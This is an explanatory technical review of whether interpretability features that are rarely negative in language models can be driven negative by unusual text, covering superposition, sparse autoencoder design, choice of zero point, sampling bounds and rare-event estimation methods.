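# Features that are rarely negative in neural networks, and whether adversarial text can make them so

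## What features are and why one sign can be rare

A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a sentence or the presence of a topic, that a neural network encodes in the numbers it computes. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and the further the numbers lie along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Values along a direction can be positive or negative, but for many features ordinary text seems to use only one sign. For example, a passage about chess may give a high value along some direction and a passage about anything else a value near zero, while hardly any passage gives a value well below zero. It is unclear whether unusual text could produce a strongly negative value, and what the network would do if it did.

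No published study appears to measure how rarely a feature goes negative, find text that makes that same feature negative, and observe the result, so the evidence comes from separate lines of work.

### From text to directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the next steps. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the model adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position using the vectors at other positions. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A last step turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Both the vocabulary and the number of positions the model can handle are finite.

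In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of this sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and the weights to match without changing the model, so anyone looking for a feature there has to look for a direction rather than a coordinate.

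Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this precise. They treat the network up to a given layer as a function f from token sequences to vectors, and a feature as a function z from token sequences to single numbers. A feature in this sense belongs to the text: a passage is about dogs to some degree whether or not any network processes it. The network represents m features linearly if

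f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

for every token sequence x, where each aᵢ is a fixed vector. The claim that networks work this way is the linear representation hypothesis, and how far it holds is disputed. Braun separates a weak version, on which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version that covers nearly all of them, and he judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. Part of the counter-evidence he cites is a set of features arranged like the shells of an onion, where distance along an axis separates different classes instead of measuring degree. For a feature like that the sign may mean very little. Questions about sign make most sense for the features that do behave like directions, and there seem to be plenty of those.

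There can also be more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks that exploit this, an arrangement they call superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the measured values of the features that overlap with it shift a little. The interference is tolerable if features are sparse, with only a few active on any given input. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, roughly k² log m dimensions are enough to recover every feature by a linear measurement to within a fixed error, and that the number needed cannot be much lower. A network can therefore store far more features than it can tolerate being active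 at once.

### A reading with a sign

To give a feature a sign, one needs a direction and a place to measure from. Let u be the feature direction, a vector of length one, and let c be the zero point, an activation that counts as neutral. The signed reading of a token sequence x is

r(x) = u · (f(x) − c),

with f(x) taken at the last token of x. The rare side of the feature is the sign that r almost never takes on the training distribution. By convention that sign is negative here; if it is positive, one can flip u.

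The choice of c can determine whether a feature is rarely or usually negative, even though it doesn't change the network. Suppose that text unrelated to chess sits at 2 along the chess direction and text about chess at 10. Measured from 2, the readings are 0 and 8, so neither is negative. Measured from the midpoint, 6, they are −4 and 4, so nearly all text has a negative reading.

The choice of u also matters because of interference, the overlap between the directions of different features. Suppose a network encodes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (−0.6, 0.8) in a two-dimensional space. Projecting a happy text with no cats in it onto the cat direction gives −0.6, only because the two directions overlap. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish the vector along which a network represents a feature from the probe vector that best recovers it. In this example, the probe (1, 0.75) gives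 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A negative reading along the representation vector may reflect only such an overlap.

### What can lie on the negative side

Suppose a researcher records r(x) over a large sample of text and finds many values near zero, a long tail of positive values and almost none well below zero. Quite different mechanisms inside the network could produce this distribution.

The negative side of a feature, such as one for a topic, may simply be empty. As Elhage and colleagues note, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a token to refer to him by a negative amount. However, *What is Missing?* (2026) describes neurons that encode the absence of a concept. The concept suppresses the neuron, while a constant term or some other concept keeps it active the rest of the time. If the neuron's activation function permits negative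 outputs, its output can have one sign when the concept is present and the other when it is absent. If presence is counted as positive, negative values would then be common but would mean only that the concept is absent, and moving the zero point to the typical value for absence would make the negative side look empty again.

The negative side may instead carry the opposite concept. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, compared sentences that differ only in whether they contain "man" or "woman", and found a single direction whose value is positive for one and negative for the other. They used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Their variant keeps the negative values that most versions discard. Braun gives sentiment and size as other examples. Both ends of such a direction are common in general text, but one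 can be rare if the training data is lopsided. If a model were trained mostly on legal contracts, for example, its data would contain plenty of formal language and hardly any slang, so its formality direction could look one-sided even though the other end has a meaning.

How researchers find a direction affects which of these they are likely to see. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) compares directions fitted to positive and opposite examples with directions fitted to positive and neutral ones, then tests whether amplifying activations strengthens each pole on its own examples. With one of its methods, directions fitted to opposites strengthened both poles on average in all thirty conditions, while those fitted to neutral examples did so in only seven. Comparing examples that have a property with examples that lack it therefore seems to be a poor way to learn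 about the property's opposite, even when the network has one.

Finally, the negative side may carry a feature unrelated to the positive one. The neurons of many language models allow this. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes the usual gated design, in which each neuron takes two measurements of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear gate, multiplies the result by the other, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the product. The gate is mostly positive but the other measurement can have either sign, so one neuron can add its output vector to the stream on some texts and subtract it on others. The design doesn't require those two kinds of text to be opposites.

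How to make the feature negative depends on what its negative side holds. If that side holds an opposite concept, a person can guess what to write. If it holds an unrelated feature, suitable text exists, but the meaning of the positive side doesn't help anyone find it. If it is empty, there is no subject to write about, and a negative reading would have to come from something like the accidental overlap between "happy" and "cat".

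### Two features on one line

The smallest example of unrelated features sharing a direction comes from Elhage and colleagues. Their synthetic features are never negative: each is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two of them, x₁ and x₂, and the network has a single dimension in which to store both. One solution is to store the difference,

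h = x₁ − x₂,

and to recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The two features form what the paper calls an antipodal pair, since their directions are exactly opposite.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | recovered x₁ | recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
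| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, recovery is perfect because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative value to 0. Without the ReLU, the first row would give −0.8 for the second feature. When both are active, they cancel, and each recovered value falls short by the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so two features at full strength give the same result as no features at all.

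Whether sharing the dimension reduces error depends on how often both features are active. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and both matter equally. The expected squared error from sharing is p²/3. If the network instead gives the whole dimension to x₁ and always guesses the average value for x₂, the error is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives a lower error when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, its error is about 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for the dedicated dimension.

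Larger toy networks also learn this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 features in 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks placed features in antipodal pairs, in which two features share a line and each takes up half a dimension. When features seldom or never occur together, the networks tend to place them so that they interfere negatively. Sharing a line does the least harm in that case. This suggests that when the rare side of a line holds an unrelated feature, that feature probably doesn't turn up in the same text as the one on the common side.

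One of the two features can be much rarer than the other. Suppose x₁ is active on 5% of inputs and x₂ on one in 10,000. Then h falls below −0.5 on about one input in 20,000, so a sample of 10,000 inputs would probably contain no such value, and the researcher would see a one-sided feature. But h still reaches −1 whenever x₂ is at full strength and x₁ is absent, and the network handles that input correctly.

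A feature can probably be too rare for a network to represent at all. In another toy experiment, five equally sparse features shared two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them sparse enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in antipodal pairs. How far these results carry over to real language models is uncertain, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, because the networks were tiny and the features were synthetic.

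### How rare, and whether possible

"This feature is never negative" can be a claim about frequency or about possibility, and the two need different evidence. Both claims use a threshold τ > 0 so that small fluctuations around the zero point don't count. The claim about frequency is that r(x) < −τ has low probability when x is drawn from the training distribution. The claim about possibility is that no token sequence x, however strange, gives r(x) < −τ.

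A reading is reachable if the unmodified network produces it on some token sequence that fits in its context window, the longest input it accepts. A feature's lowest reachable value is the minimum of r(x) over all such sequences. This minimum exists because a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of L positions allow only finitely many sequences, V + V² + … + Vᴸ in total. Some sequence takes the feature below −τ exactly when the feature's lowest reachable value is below −τ.

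A feature's activation has a minimum over all possible inputs, but finding it is hard. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 positions give about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences, too many to check one by one. Sampling from the training distribution helps only partly. One reading below −τ proves that such readings are reachable, but even a billion readings above −τ don't rule them out for the remaining sequences. Researchers can also force the activation to a negative value by adding a multiple of u while the network runs. That shows how the later layers respond to the value, but not whether any text can produce it.

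Some text might give a feature a negative reading even if ordinary text never does. If features add up linearly, the reading of a text includes a small contribution from every active feature whose vector overlaps with u. Twenty features at strength 1, each with an overlap of −0.05, lower the reading by 1, even if none of them is related to the feature under study. A text built for the purpose might combine those twenty even if ordinary text never does. This is one reason to take interference seriously even if it does little harm on typical inputs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the corresponding effect in a network's weights a central issue for moving from explaining single examples to reasoning about a model as a whole. A claim about every possible input requires reasoning about the whole model.

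Training gives little direct information about how a network behaves when a feature takes its rare sign. Suppose h is never negative in the training data. A later layer that uses h and one that uses ReLU(h) then behave identically on every training example, but they differ when h is negative. If text can make h negative, the network may do something that nobody has observed and that training never corrected.

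There is some evidence that attackers can exploit the geometry of features, but it doesn't come from language models. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful input changes as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers with more classes than internal dimensions and used a standard gradient method to search for such changes. The directions of these changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. They report that the findings persist in an image model to which they had added a narrow layer to induce superposition. These attacks could alter every input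 number by any small amount, whereas a text attack on a language model has to use whole tokens from a fixed list.

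## How to measure how rarely a feature is negative

To measure how rarely a feature is negative, a researcher chooses a direction, a zero point, and a corpus (a body of text to run through the model), records the signed reading at every token, and counts the readings below −τ. The choice of direction, zero point, or corpus can make a feature look one-sided when it isn't, or hide that it is.

### Which direction to read

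A neuron's input weights define a direction in the residual stream, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has directions for each of its latents, the entries of its dictionary. A researcher can also construct a direction from examples labelled for a property. One method is to subtract the average activation of examples without the property from the average of examples with it, which gives a difference of class means. Another is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activation.

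A difference of class means picks up everything that separates the two sets of examples. If the chess examples come from newspaper columns and the others from novels, the direction partly measures newspaper style, and a novel may get a negative reading because of its style. A probe can learn to discount style only if the examples include chess in novels and other subjects in newspapers.

An SAE has two directions for each latent. Given an activation a, a standard SAE computes the latent's value as

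value = ReLU(w · a + b),

where w is the latent's encoder direction and b is its encoder bias. It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the latent's value and adding the results to a constant vector, the decoder bias. In the terms that Garg and colleagues use, the encoder direction is a probe vector and the decoder direction is a representation vector.

A feature's probe vector and representation vector can point in very different directions even when the probes work well. Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction that starts from nearly perpendicular vectors, one per feature. They add a multiple of one shared vector to every representation vector and the same multiple of a different shared vector to every probe vector. If the multiple is 3, a feature's probe and representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, while the representation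 vectors of any two features have one of about 0.9. Suppose one feature has the value −1 and three others have the value 1. The first feature's probe correctly gives about −1, but projecting onto its representation vector gives about 17, because that projection mostly measures the total of all the active features.

Such extremes require long vectors. If neither vector is longer than 1.1 and the probe recovers features between −1 and 1 to within 0.05, Garg and colleagues' result implies that the vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.79. Computing the similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is therefore worthwhile before trusting either. When they differ substantially, the encoder direction is better for estimating the feature's value, because it is trained to do so.

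### Reading before the activation function

A ReLU latent is never negative, so measuring how often a feature is negative requires recording its pre-activation, w · a + b. Neurons should also be recorded before their activation function. Many networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, whose output never falls below about −0.17 however negative its input is.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave an early demonstration of how many negative components a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can hide, in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They computed a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) in the small model Gemma 2 2B. The vector was the average difference in activations over 340 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair ended in a corrigible answer and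 the other did not. Of the latents that activated on either kind of prompt, 51.2% activated more strongly on the prompts without corrigibility. The steering vector should therefore have a negative component along about half of these latents, but the SAE gave that half a value of 0.00.

The SAE could also assign a positive value to the wrong latent. Latent 14004 activated strongly on the prompts without corrigibility and not on the others, so its value for the steering vector should have been negative. Instead, the SAE assigned a positive value to latent 3517, which rarely activated on either kind of prompt but has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with latent 14004.

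These results are partly outdated, since newer SAEs can keep both signs. They also concern differences between activations, not single activations. If a latent's reading is 0 on one prompt and 12 on the other, the difference is −12 although neither reading is negative. Mayne and colleagues therefore did not show that any text gives these latents a negative reading. But the overlap between latents also affects ordinary activations. Adding the direction of latent 14004 at strength 10 to an activation lowers its projection on the direction of latent 3517 by 8.2. Anyone who finds negative readings for one latent should check whether a latent that points the opposite way was active on the same tokens.

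### Where to put zero

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) uses the average activation of examples that lack a behaviour as the zero point for measuring it. The paper explains why the natural default, the origin (the activation whose coordinates are all 0), is a poor choice. Typical activations often lie far from the origin, and the typical level of a behaviour in a network is usually not "none".

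The effect on the sign can be large. Suppose French text makes up 2% of tokens and has a projection of −70 on some direction, while all other text has a projection of −80. Suppose also that the decoder bias of an SAE has a projection of −74.

| Zero point | Its projection | Reading, not French | Reading, French | Share of readings below −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | −80 | −70 | 100% |
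| Corpus mean | −79.8 | −0.2 | 9.8 | 0% |
| Decoder bias | −74 | −6 | 4 | 98% |
| Mean of text that is not French | −80 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Whether a feature counts as always, nearly always or never negative depends on where zero is set. Average projections can be far from zero in practice. Mayne and colleagues found that random text had a strongly negative average projection onto the direction of latent 4888, and that the SAE had learnt an encoder bias of 86.20 to cancel it. When they gave the SAE a vector of zeros, latent 4888 had an activation of 89.06, even though such a vector contains no features.

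The encoder bias sets its own zero point, because the pre-activation w · a + b is zero where w · a = −b. But training can also set the bias so that a latent stays off when the evidence for it is weak, so a slightly negative pre-activation may mean only that the latent is off. Probes have a similar problem, since a probe's constant term usually puts zero between the two classes, like the midpoint in the chess example.

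The decoder bias is what an SAE outputs when all its latents are off, which makes it a natural zero point. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the decoder bias from the activation and projects the result onto the latent's decoder direction before applying any threshold. But the decoder bias may not match each feature's neutral level, as the made-up value of −74 illustrates.

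The corpus mean works well for rare features, but if half the corpus were French, the mean would have a projection of −75 and the readings would be −5 and 5. With labelled examples, the safest zero point seems to be the average of those without the property, because it doesn't depend on how common the property is. Without labels, the median reading over the corpus is a reasonable substitute for a rare feature. Real readings scatter around the values in the table, and even with a good zero point about half of the text without French would have slightly negative readings, so the threshold τ has to be larger than this scatter. Reporting the count for more than one zero point also helps, since a feature that is one-sided relative to only one of them is a weak case.

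### Which text to use

The claim that a feature is rarely negative is about the training distribution, but researchers often can't sample from that. Wieciech and colleagues recorded activations of the model Pythia-1B on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, although Pythia was trained on The Pile, which also contains source code and scientific papers. OpenWebText is a sensible substitute for many purposes, but if a feature's negative side represents something in source code, the feature may never be negative on a sample of web pages.

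The share of the training data that a substitute corpus fails to represent matters more than the size of the sample. Suppose the corpus lacks a kind of text that makes up 5% of the training data. Even if a researcher measured the feature perfectly on the other 95%, it could still be negative on all of the missing 5%. The best remedy is to sample many kinds of text separately and report a count for each. If a model's developer has not published the training data, the researcher can only make a claim about the substitute corpus.

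The length of the sampled texts also limits the measurement. In a left-to-right language model, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A sequence of 128 tokens therefore gives the feature's activation on 128 texts, of lengths 1 to 128, but does not show how the feature behaves after several thousand tokens.

### Summarising the readings

The fraction of readings below −τ measures how rarely a feature is negative. A low fraction does not establish that the feature is one-sided, because a feature that hardly varies has few readings beyond τ in either direction. To measure one-sidedness, one can divide the number of readings above τ by the number below −τ. Latents that never activate have no readings above τ and should be left out. There can be many of them. At one setting, 83.5% of the latents were inactive in a conventional SAE that Wieciech and colleagues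 trained for comparison.

Skewness describes the asymmetry of the whole distribution. If m is the mean of the readings and s is their standard deviation, then

skewness = average of ((r − m) / s)³.

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large deviations much more weight, so a long positive tail makes the skewness positive. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero. Moving the zero point changes r and m equally, so the skewness stays the same. Skewness is therefore a useful check on which side has the longer tail, but not on whether any reading is negative.

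Skewness is also insensitive to rare negative readings. In the French example, with zero set at the mean of the other text, 98% of readings are 0 and 2% are 10, which gives a skewness of 6.86. If one token in 10,000 has a reading of −10 instead of 0, the skewness falls only to 6.77, while the tail ratio falls from infinity to 200. A single extreme value can change skewness more than all those negative readings do. Among a million readings, one that is 100 standard deviations from the mean changes the skewness by about 1.

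Researchers have used skewness to decide which end of an axis to call positive. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding axes along which a dataset's coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. The sign of each axis is arbitrary because flipping it doesn't affect independence. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. They first subtracted the mean and whitened the data, making the coordinates uncorrelated and giving each a variance of 1. They then ran ICA and flipped every axis with negative skewness.

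The words with the highest values on an axis then tended to share a subject. One of the 300 axes had "cars" and "ferrari" near the top, and another had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles". "Ferrari" also had a high value on an axis for Italian things. The values on these axes were much further from a Gaussian (normal) distribution than those from principal component analysis, which chooses axes by variance alone.

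This fits the idea that many features mainly use one side of their axis. But flipping the axes makes every skewness positive, so only the size of the skewness is evidence. A sample from a symmetric feature will be slightly skewed by chance, and flipping the axis so that the longer tail is positive makes the feature look slightly one-sided. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the sign on one half of the corpus and counting negative readings on the other half.

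### What a count of zero allows

Suppose that none of n independent samples gives a reading below −τ. If each sample has probability p of giving one, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. A larger p would make the result even less likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p.

For each model, Wieciech and colleagues collected 250,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 32 million tokens. If a researcher found no negative readings in a sample of this size and the tokens were independent, the upper bound on the rate of negative readings would be about 9 in 100 million per token. But neighbouring tokens are not independent. A passage about chess tends to give high readings on a chess feature at many tokens, and a passage that makes a feature negative would probably do so at several tokens too. If only the sequences are independent, the bound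 is 3/250,000, or 12 in a million, and it applies to the share of sequences with at least one negative reading.

The two figures differ by a factor of 128, and the correct bound depends on how much negative readings cluster within sequences. If sequences with at least one negative reading have k on average, the rate per token is the rate per sequence multiplied by k/128. The upper bound per token is then about 0.09 in a million for k = 1, 0.94 in a million for k = 10, and 12 in a million for k = 128. A sample with no negative readings can't be used to estimate k, so the cautious bound is 12 in a million.

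Even this may be too optimistic, because sequences from the same document resemble each other. If the corpus has many sequences per document, the number of documents is a safer value for n. A researcher who chooses a feature because it was never negative in a sample also needs fresh data for the bound. Wieciech and colleagues set aside 5% of their sequences, or 12,500, for testing. If a feature were never negative in those, the bound would be 240 in a million.

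Bounds like these still allow many negative readings in ordinary text, and they don't apply to text written to make the feature negative. At a rate of 12 in a million, a training corpus of a billion such sequences would contain about 12,000 in which the feature goes negative. Finding one negative sequence among the 250,000 would raise the upper bound to about 19 in a million, but it would also show that the feature can be negative.

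### What to compare the count with

A count of negative values is hard to interpret without a comparison. One option is to compute the same statistics for a few thousand random directions, treated in the same way as the feature direction. A random direction mixes small contributions from many features, and such sums tend towards a symmetric Gaussian distribution. If the random directions are as one-sided as the feature, the asymmetry probably comes from the activations as a whole.

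Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a few coordinates of a transformer's activations typically have a scale orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A random direction that overlaps with one of these coordinates will mostly measure that coordinate.

Another comparison is with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as the activations. Readings from it along any direction are normally distributed with the same mean m and standard deviation s as the real readings, so the expected fraction below −τ is

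Φ((−τ − m) / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the French example, m is 0.2 and s is 1.4. For τ = 5, the formula gives about 1 in 10,000, or roughly 3,300 of 32 million tokens. If the real count is zero, the negative side is much emptier than the spread of the readings would suggest. But if s were 0.5, the Gaussian would also predict no readings below −5, and a count of zero would show only that the feature varies little compared with τ.

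The 3/n bound needs a correction when testing a whole dictionary. A latent whose true rate of negative readings is exactly 3/n has a 5% chance of showing none in n sequences. The larger dictionaries of Wieciech and colleagues have 32,768 latents, so if every latent had this rate, about 1,600 would show no negative readings by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of latents, which gives a bound that holds for all of them at once with 95% confidence. The 3 in 3/n then becomes the natural logarithm of 32,768/0.05, which is about 13.4. For 250,000 sequences, the bound rises from 12 to 54 in a million.

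### Estimating beyond the sample

The sampling bound is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a bound of one in a billion needs 3 billion independent samples without a negative reading. Several methods for estimating such small probabilities use far fewer samples, but they were designed for rare outputs, and some work poorly on feature readings.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a small transformer ranks a particular token as the most likely next one. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input with independently drawn tokens. They ran the models on 2³² (about 4 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities. They then tested each method on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

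Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the event more common, and corrects for this by weighting each input x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. If the event happens on one in ten of the new inputs, and those inputs have an average weight of one in ten million, the estimate is one in 100 million. They used gradients to find tokens that make the event more likely. To adapt this to a feature, one would favour tokens that lower r(x) instead of tokens that raise the target's score.

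The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the activations or outputs from ordinary samples and computes the probability of the event under that distribution. The simplest version fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. A more complex version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then produces n² artificial activations from n real ones.

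Importance sampling did best, followed by recombining parts of activations, while the Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing a constant. For a feature reading, recombination in its original form wouldn't help. Wu and Hilton whiten the activations, then split each one so that one part lies along the shortest route to the event. When the event is r < −τ, that part alone determines the reading. The recombined activations then have the same readings as the real ones, and if none of those is negative, the estimate is zero. A different split could produce new readings, but the estimate would depend on the choice of split and on whether the parts are independent.

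Importance sampling requires the probability p(x) of each input, which nobody knows for real text. Wu and Hilton suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution. The method also has to find at least one input that produces the event, or its estimate is zero. They point out that this can be the wrong approach in principle, because for a cryptographic hash function it is easy to estimate how often a given output occurs but computationally infeasible to find an input that produces it.

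Using the same models and inputs, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events, while recombination gave estimates that were too high, especially for these events. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a user of the method wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to the event, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the level they have reached. It repeats this until the activations reach the event, then multiplies the fractions that survived each round. If a tenth survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸.

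Under a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. Recombination could do better under measures that heavily penalise underestimates, because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the more serious error for a claim that a feature is almost never negative, so recombination has some appeal there.

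The new method moves activations according to a fitted distribution, whose shape matters a lot. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning experiments, using a Gaussian gave a median loss 5.12 times higher than using a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. But their Student-t distribution is symmetric about its centre in every direction, so fitting it to a feature with a long positive tail would produce an equally long negative tail. Studying one-sided features would require an asymmetric distribution. The method may also generate activations that no text produces.

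We can also extrapolate from the tail of the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) score each query by the probability that it elicits a certain behaviour. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score is nearly linear in the score when scores are high. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 900 queries they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They caution that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are sampled, since only ten determine the line.

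The same calculation works for the lowest reading in each sequence. Suppose that of 250,000 sequences, ten have a reading below −1 and one has a reading below −1.6. Each tenfold drop in frequency then lowers the reading by 0.6, and extending the line gives a reading below −3 in about one sequence in 54 million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics behind such forecasts, to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a risk threshold. If each query exceeds it independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is the earlier upper bound of 12 in a million, the chance of at least one negative sequence among 100,000 new ones is 70%.

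Extending the line assumes that whatever causes the mildly negative readings also causes the strongly negative ones. This assumption fails if the negative direction represents a separate, rare feature. The ten lowest readings might all come from interference between common features, while the rare feature produces a reading of −8 in one sequence in ten million. The line would put the frequency of such a reading near 10⁻¹⁶, about a billion times too low. Fitting the tail more carefully can't correct this error if the sample doesn't contain the rare feature.

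A method that worked from the network's weights might avoid the problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops one for multilayer perceptrons (a simple kind of network) with random weights. The method estimates average outputs without running the network on samples, and the paper also applies the approach to low-probability events. Parulekar and Liu note that its guarantees and experiments cover untrained networks with inputs from simple known distributions, but the question about features concerns trained language models and real text.

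## What recording both signs has shown

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) output zero whenever a latent's reading is negative, so their outputs don't show which text, if any, produces negative readings. Some newer SAEs keep the sign. In these, many directions represent something on both the positive and negative sides, but the texts on the two sides seldom look like opposites.

### Why most sparse autoencoders show one sign

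Zhu and colleagues derive the common SAE designs from a single optimisation problem. Suppose the dictionary is fixed, with its directions as the columns of a matrix D and its decoder bias as a vector b. To describe an activation a by a list z of latent values, one minimises

½‖a − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, R(z) is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

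The proximal gradient method solves such problems by alternating two steps. The first step changes z to reduce the reconstruction error and ignores the penalty. The proximal step then replaces the result, u, with the z that minimises ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z), which keeps z close to u but lowers the penalty. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first step gives

u = Dᵀ(a − b).

Each entry of u is the signed reading of one latent, measured from the decoder bias. An SAE's encoder performs one round of this method. Since one round gives only a rough solution, the SAE learns its own weights and biases instead of using Dᵀ and −Dᵀb.

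The negative readings are still present in u, but the proximal step removes them because the usual penalties rule out negative entries in z. If R(z) is the sum of the entries, each entry minimises ½(z − u)² + λz over z ≥ 0, and the solution is max(u − λ, 0), a shifted ReLU. If R(z) is the number of nonzero entries, keeping a positive reading u adds λ to the objective, while replacing it with 0 adds ½u². The solution therefore keeps u when it is at least √(2λ), a rule known as JumpReLU. Replacing the penalty with a limit of k nonzero entries gives TopK, which keeps the k largest readings and sets any negative ones among them to 0.

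AbsTopK is TopK with negative entries allowed. It keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. The table shows the result of applying each rule to five made-up readings, and the squared error each rule would give if the five directions were perpendicular.

| Rule | Latent values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (u itself) | 3, −5, 1, −0.5, 2 | 0 |
| ReLU, λ = 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 28.25 |
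| JumpReLU, λ = 2 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 26.25 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 26.25 |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | 3, −5, 0, 0, 0 | 5.25 |

A non-negative SAE can represent the reading of −5 only if it has another latent that points the opposite way. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits concepts such as gender into two latents. AbsTopK avoids the split, although it still drops weak negative readings such as −0.5. Because it uses both signs during training, it can also learn different directions from those a non-negative SAE learns.

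### How strong the case for AbsTopK is

The main evidence that one AbsTopK latent can hold two opposite concepts is a single case study of a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. It shows that such latents can exist, but not how common they are or what else activates this one. Examining the latent's strongest positive and negative activations across a large corpus would show whether it really tracks gender. Testing sentences with "person" would also help. If the latent were near zero on these, its two signs would mark departures in opposite directions from a neutral case. If its values were similar to those for "man", it would be better described as a detector for "woman" whose baseline is positive rather than zero.

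Zhu and colleagues also compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity, and the models predicted text better when their activations were replaced with its reconstructions than with those of the other two methods. These results are weak evidence about what negative readings mean, because keeping a large negative reading reduces the error whether it comes from an opposite concept or an unrelated one. In the table above, AbsTopK has the lowest error even though the five readings don't represent anything.

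In the same paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhu and colleagues also scored the three SAEs on six standard tasks at two layers of each model. According to the main text, AbsTopK did best on every task, but in the detailed results of the October 2025 version it came first in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. Its losses included two of the eight tests of whether a few latents are enough to classify text, and two of the eight tests of whether separate latents hold different facts about cities and other entities.

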